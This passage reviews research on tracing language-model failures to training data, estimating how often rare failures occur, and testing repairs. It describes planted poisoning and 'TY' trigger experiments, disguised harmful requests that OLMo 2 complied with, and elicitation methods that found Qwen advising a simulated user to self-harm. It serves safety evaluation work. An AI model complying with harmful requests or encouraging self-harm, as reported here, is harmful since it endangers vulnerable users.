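*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) traces failures with a method called representation gradient tracing, or RepT. For the failure and each training example, RepT records the model's activity at the last token of the prompt, which should summarise the request, and the gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how the activity would have to change to produce that response. It joins the two into one list of numbers and ranks the training examples by how closely their lists match the failure's.

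Li and colleagues tested RepT on models with planted faults. In one test, they mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 ordinary ones. In another, they added the letters "TY" to 5% of 5,000 prompts and changed the tone of the responses. In a third, 100 of 1,000 examples contained a factual error, such as giving the symbol for silver as Na, the symbol for sodium. Models trained on these mixtures showed the planted behaviour in 78% to 100% of tests, compared with 0% to 11% for models trained on clean data.

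Planted examples made up 98% to 100% of RepT's 100 top-ranked examples in the harmful and "TY" tests, and 88% to 98% in the tests with factual errors. For LESS, a gradient method, the share was 43% to 56% in the harmful tests and little or no better than chance in the "TY" tests. On a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned in full, RepT took 26 minutes, LESS took 140 hours, and influence functions ran out of memory. When fine-tuning changed only a small set of added parameters, the difference in speed between RepT and LESS was much smaller, and on a 70-billion-parameter model LESS was slightly faster.

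These tests were probably easier than tracing a natural failure, because the planted examples had something conspicuous in common with the failures. Searching for "TY" or "Na" might have found many of them, but Li and colleagues compared RepT only with gradient methods. The comparison with clean data shows that the planted examples together caused the behaviour, but not that RepT's highest-ranked examples contributed most. The main experiments don't include retraining without those examples.

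In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did retrain, and they studied a failure that nobody had planted. OLMo 2, another open model from Ai2, refused harmful requests on their own but complied 7.6% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The failure appeared after preference training, in which each example pairs a preferred response with a rejected one.

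To get a direction for each training example, their method subtracts the model's average activity on the rejected response from its average activity on the preferred one. They calculate the same kind of difference between harmful and harmless responses to 150 prompts, and use the average, which they call the probe, as the direction for the failure. They suspect the training examples whose directions best match the probe. In many of these, the request was harmful, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused.

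Xiao and Aranguri removed the most suspect of the 378,341 examples and retrained the model. They compared the probe with LESS and with a language model that judged how harmful each response was. The table gives the rate of harmful responses after each removal.

| Examples removed | 3,000 | 12,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Chosen by LESS | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
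| Chosen by the judge | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Chosen by the probe | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The probe did best with 30,000 removals but did worse than both other methods with 3,000. With random removals, the rate varied between 6.7% and 8.2%, so differences of about one percentage point may be noise, including the probe's advantage over the judge at 30,000.

Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the 30,000 examples the probe selected lowered the rate further, to 1.7%. But swapping 30,000 random examples lowered it to 5.0%, so not all of this improvement came from finding the right examples. Swapping 30,000 examples also reduced the model's score on school mathematics problems from 72.5% to about 68%, however they were chosen.

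Ranking all the examples cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the search for the 150 prompts, which LESS also used. For that search, Xiao and Aranguri collected 100 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without the added instruction, from the model before and after preference training. If every combination got 100 replies, the total was 3.2 million.

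### Similarity and causation

RepT and the probe both rank training examples by how much they resemble the failure, so they can flag examples that didn't contribute to it and miss some that did. A training example that correctly explains why 2023 had no 29 February looks much like a leap-year error but may have helped prevent it. The prompts used to train Tülu 3 to push back on other subjects don't resemble its denials about inventions, yet they made those denials more common.

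Different methods also rank different training examples highly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods based on gradients, internal activity, text embeddings or shared words. Methods that used the same kind of information agreed moderately well, but agreement between kinds was low and varied with the task. A high rank from one method is therefore a reason to test an example by retraining without it, which gives stronger evidence.

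Retraining can also mislead if the developer removes too few examples. Suppose 500 worked examples treat every February as having 28 days. If the developer removes them one at a time, the model will still make the error, and each example will seem harmless. The developer has to remove all 500 together. For comparison, they should also retrain without a random group of the same size, as Xiao and Aranguri did. They should repeat the retraining, because two runs on the same data can differ.

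### A few examples or a broad pattern

Few of the failures traced so far seem to come from a single "bad apple". The closest case is Tülu 3's refusals about the iPhone 13, which were traced to several training examples. A few hundred examples were enough to cause its errors about inventions and about who made other models. These subjects are narrow, and the training data may have contained little that contradicted those examples. That would explain why adding true claims about inventions helped, as did removing the denials.

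OLMo 2's failure was spread much more widely across the training data. Removing the probe's top 3,000 examples left about two-thirds of the harmful responses, and removing 30,000 still left more than a third. Xiao and Aranguri had more success removing all the data from four of the 20 language models that had written the training responses. When they used a variant of the probe to choose the four, the rate of harmful responses fell to 1.2%. But that removed at least 92,000 examples, almost a quarter of the dataset, and they don't report what removing a random quarter would have done.

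Facts learned from large bodies of text can be even harder to trace to their source. In Sindlinger and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the full model had learned roughly 660 of the tested facts. They removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of such a fact, along with many that mentioned only one part, and trained a new model, which still got about 60% of those facts right.

Murray and colleagues don't report how many failures TURF couldn't trace, so it's unclear which kind of cause is more common. It makes sense to search first for any rare name or phrase in the failing prompt, since that takes very little effort, and then to look for features shared by many examples. Scoring individual examples is most useful when neither search finds anything.

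### When the training data are secret

Outsiders can't use any of these tracing methods on a model whose training data are secret. Murray and colleagues found failures in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, but traced only those of Tülu 3. Claude Haiku 4.5's denials of correct sums resemble Tülu 3's denials about inventions, so they might also come from training examples that correct users' mistakes, but only Anthropic can check this.

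If a developer releases versions of a model from different stages of training, outsiders can compare them to find where a failure arose, even without seeing the data. OLMo 2 almost never complied with the disguised harmful requests before preference training, so the failure must have arisen during that stage. Outsiders can also write a few hundred examples of the suspected pattern and fine-tune the earlier version on them. If the failure appears, such data can cause it, although the developer's own data may have caused it in another way.

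Removing the suspect examples and repeating the original training requires access to much more than the finished model. Xiao and Aranguri say they chose OLMo because no other recent, competitive open models came with their post-training data, training code and intermediate versions.

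## Estimating how often a failure occurs and checking that a repair holds

Retraining is expensive, so a developer who knows what causes a failure still has to decide whether it is common enough to repair. The error rate on a challenge dataset doesn't show how common the failure is, because the items were chosen to be difficult.

### From a challenge dataset to ordinary use

The number of failures in use depends on how often prompts contain the trigger and how often the model then fails. Suppose a trigger appears in one prompt in 20,000 and causes a failure 40% of the time. A challenge dataset made only of prompts with the trigger would show an error rate of 40%. Of ten million ordinary prompts, about 500 would contain the trigger, and the model would fail on about 200 of them, or one in 50,000 of all prompts. Whether to repair the failure also depends on its severity, since 200 replies that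 encourage self-harm would justify a repair even though 200 miscounted dates might not.

Random testing would probably miss this failure. If a model fails on a share *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* random prompts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 3,000 prompts, that chance is 5% when *p* is about one in 1,000, so a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. Ten million prompts could still produce up to about 10,000 failures. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs*, make the general point that *n* samples are bad at detecting probabilities below 1/*n*. To have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-50,000 failure at least once, the tester would need to run about 150,000 prompts and judge every reply.

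Measuring how often the trigger appears separately from how often the model fails on it takes much less work. If a program can recognise the trigger, the developer can count it in usage logs without judging any replies. A million logged prompts would contain it about 50 times, which is enough to estimate its frequency to within about 28%. The developer can then estimate the failure rate from a few hundred test prompts that contain the trigger. However, the result covers only this trigger, and the test prompts have to resemble the ones that users write.

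OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need a known trigger. Developers take past conversations with identifying details removed, have a new model write the next reply, and check the result. The failure rates then reflect real use, and developers can compare them with what users encounter after release. Agents are harder to test this way because the developer may have to rebuild the files or websites the original agent was using. Outsiders can use public chat collections, but these don't represent a company's actual traffic. The method is also less precise when failures are very rare, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*.

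### Forecasting from a smaller sample

A test without any failures can still show which prompts came closest to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set of prompts.

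Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Their method assumes that, for large *n*,

−log(−log *Q*(*n*)) = *A* log *n* + *B*

and estimates the constants *A* and *B* from the ten riskiest test prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so making *n* ten times larger divided the logarithm by 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 twice more gives about −2.05, so the riskiest prompt in 100,000 should cause the behaviour about 13% of the time.

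Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they usually forecast the probability of one specific harmful sentence. Their forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts. Forecasts were closer when the researchers sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword, but that experiment was smaller.

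The method assumes that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source. This assumption fails if users find new uses for a model or attackers adapt to it. The method also assumes that the test is large enough for the straight-line pattern to have begun. The forecast is fitted to only ten points, so a different sample of prompts can noticeably change it. In the experiments, the larger set was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, so forecasts for billions of prompts remain unchecked.

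### Sampling from a model that fails more often

A failure may appear only after thousands of replies to the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave one reply to each, choosing the most likely word every time, but it complied at least once with 74.0% when it gave 10,000 varied replies to each.

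Errors by the judge could inflate the second figure. If the judge wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless replies, it would flag at least one reply to 63% of the requests. But it flagged replies from Olmo-3-7B to only 17.9% of the requests, so it is unlikely to make mistakes that often.

To avoid drawing 10,000 replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw replies from a proposal model that produces harmful ones more often, then correct for the difference. Their proposal model is the target model with its internal activity pushed in a direction associated with harmful replies. The estimate from *k* replies is

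*P̂* = (1/*k*) Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)] *h*(*x*ᵢ)

where *p*(*x*ᵢ) and *q*(*x*ᵢ) are the probabilities that the target and the proposal model give to reply *x*ᵢ, and *h*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the target model writes a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the proposal model makes every harmful reply 2,000 times as likely. About 100 of 500 replies from the proposal model will be harmful. Each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful reply, so the estimate is (100/2,000)/500 = 0.0001, which matches the target model's true rate. With 500 replies from the target model itself, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing a harmful reply.

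In the experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling. It can easily underestimate the probability of a harmful reply if the proposal model rarely writes a kind of harmful reply that the target model writes. Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how often the failure occurs in use.

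### Transluce's propensity bound

Transluce used a proposal model to train investigator agents to write prompts that expose a given behaviour. This work extends *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). Rare behaviours give an agent almost no reward to learn from. If one prompt produces the behaviour once in 100,000 replies and another once in 1,000, a few replies to each probably won't include it, so the agent can't learn that the second prompt is better.

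A proposal model can write replies that show the behaviour, and a program can calculate how likely the target model is to write each one. The agent gets a higher reward for the better prompt even if the target never shows the behaviour during training. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann describes this smoother reward as a lower bound called the propensity bound (PRBO).

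The standard way to derive such a bound starts from importance sampling. If every proposed reply *x* shows the behaviour, the expected value of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) can't exceed *P*, the target's true rate for that prompt. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log *P* ≥ E[log(*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))]

where E means the average over the proposal model's replies.

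Suppose only two possible replies show the behaviour, and the target model writes one 1% of the time and the other 0.01% of the time. The true rate is 1.01%. If the proposal model writes each half the time, the ratios of target probability to proposal probability are 0.02 and 0.0002. Averaging their logarithms and exponentiating gives a lower bound of 0.2%, which is valid but far below the true rate. If the proposal model instead writes the more likely reply 99% of the time, which is roughly its share of the target's replies that show the behaviour, the bound rises to almost 1.01%. A low bound may therefore mean only that the proposal model matches the target poorly.

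According to Transluce's summary on 3Blue1Brown's site, its bound covers both how often and how strongly replies meet a written description. The agents searched for realistic prompts that would expose bad behaviour in Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models. They found that some models encouraged self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts. In one case, Qwen advised a depressed simulated user to injure themself.

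The bound applies to prompts the agent writes, so it doesn't show how often users encounter the behaviour. Schwettmann says estimating that also requires knowing how likely such situations are, from real user data or realistic simulated users.

The rates in *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), Transluce's later catalogue of strange behaviours, also correspond to the 40% in the earlier example, not to the one prompt in 20,000. *WeirdChat* lists over 1,300 patterns in six newer open models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash replying in Russian to an English question about a sinking lifeboat. It estimates each rate by sampling many replies, and the rates range from 1% to nearly 100%.

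Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a failure over many prompts, which a program generates from random numbers. To find very long replies, for example, the program keeps the prompts with the longest replies, makes small changes to them and repeats. If it keeps the top 10% twice and 30% of the next set produce replies over the length limit, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.3%. This can take as few as 200 replies. The estimates vary with how the prompts are generated, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as failure rates in actual use.

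### Amplifying what training changed

A developer who has just retrained a model may want to know about rare side effects before release. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposes exaggerating the difference between the old and new versions. At each step, both versions give every possible next token a score, or logit, which determines its probability. The method combines them as

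amplified = after + α(after − before)

and picks the next token from the result. The positive number α controls the exaggeration. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and training raised the odds of the harmful one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. With α = 1, amplification raises them by the same factor again, to 1 in 100.

In one experiment, Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, some of it bad, and then asked it about unrelated subjects. Amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common. When 5% of the advice was bad, the rate rose from 1 in 10,000 replies to 1 in 30. Some of the replies that the judge labelled harmful were mild, though. One advised a woman fed up with her husband to try building a friendship with him before leaving.

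Amplification can also give an early warning. After 5% of a training run, an OLMo 2 model still refused one harmful request in all of 50,000 replies, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. The fully trained model complied in 1 of 100, so amplification correctly predicted the direction of the change but overstated its size. Goodfire says the method is for finding behaviours, not for measuring how common they are. The method also needs logits from the model before and after training, and it is unlikely to expose a weakness that training didn't change.

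*Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes a related method that follows the path between two versions of a model. The paper tests it on harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times, predicting which ones the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 replies. The method matched the accuracy of direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer replies.

### Repairing one item or the whole failure mode

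Fixing only the item that revealed a failure is easy but not enough, as letter-counting shows. Even the largest language models used to answer that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) gives the usual explanation that models process text as tokens instead of letters. GPT-4's tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", and into different tokens if it is in capitals, so the model has to learn the spelling of each token separately.

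By November 2025, the leading models answered the famous "strawberry" question correctly. But Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to find variants that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini got wrong. Some used made-up words, and one added an extra r to "strawberry". Rabe and colleagues also present replies from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained models on the question itself.

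These are a few selected examples without a failure rate, and newer models have replaced all three, so they don't show how well current models count letters. To test a current model, a tester could generate several hundred made-up words and ask how many times a random letter appears in each. A simple program can supply the right answers. The tester should switch off any tool that runs code, because the model could otherwise use it to count the letters.

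Retesting only the question that exposed a failure can make the problem look solved when it isn't. Rabe and colleagues gave a small model information about the spelling of each token. It then answered the strawberry question correctly, while an otherwise similar model answered "2". But the repaired model answered only 27.4% of 2,450 other counting questions correctly, up from 12.6% before the repair.

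Some repair methods search for new failures during training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) trains a second model to keep finding low-reward replies as the target model changes, so that training can make those replies less likely.

### Redwood Research's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), Redwood Research tried to make a failure so rare that random testing could hardly measure it. The researchers used a classifier to stop a story-writing model from adding any sentence in which a character is injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers trained it on those examples.

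The contractors' tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the tool suggested replacements and listed first those that lowered the score most. Contractors still had to make sure that the new text described an injury.

The researchers also tested the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary passages, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these, so random testing couldn't show whether the extra training had helped. The improvement showed in how long contractors took to find another failure, which rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. Contractors didn't know which classifier they were attacking.

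These times measure how hard the failures are to find, which depends on who is looking. Doubling the time doesn't mean failures would occur half as often in use. The contractors' examples were often borderline, while the researchers, who used different strategies, found more blatant ones with the same tool.

Ziegler and colleagues also checked for side effects. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of the remaining failures predated the training. The final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, much like the original. These rejections hardly affected the stories because the program could generate another sentence. People rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

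### Retesting a repaired model

The letter-counting and injury examples suggest a procedure for testing a repair.

1. Before the repair, set aside varied items from the same failure mode and keep them out of the training data. Include similar items that need the opposite answer, because a repair can overcorrect, as AdaTest's first rounds often did.
2. Run the old and repaired models on these items several times each.
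3. Search both models for new failures with the same budget and fresh starting points, and if possible with a second search method.
4. Run any failures of the repaired model on the old one. If the old model handles them correctly, the repair probably caused them.
5. Compare the two models on a random sample of ordinary prompts and on unrelated tasks.

The set-aside items can give a much tighter limit on the remaining failures than random prompts can. For example, the trigger appears in one prompt in 20,000. If the repaired model handles 300 new prompts containing it without a failure, its failure rate on such prompts is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. The trigger would then cause at most about five failures in ten million ordinary prompts, compared with 200 before the repair. Establishing the same limit with random prompts would take about six million of them.

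Small changes on ordinary prompts are harder to interpret. Suppose 40 of 1,000 items change from right to wrong after the repair and 30 from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by one percentage point. With 70 changes, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 16 between the two counts, so a difference of 10 is weak evidence of damage. The developer should still read the 40 new errors, because if most of them involve the same subject, the repair may have created a new failure mode that doesn't show in the overall score.

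Testing can continue after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among live prompts, which could warn a developer that a model is close to a failure. The developer can also compare reported failures with the forecast. If the forecast was at most five failures in ten million prompts and users report 50 in the first million, either the trigger is more common than the developer thought or the set-aside items missed part of the failure mode.
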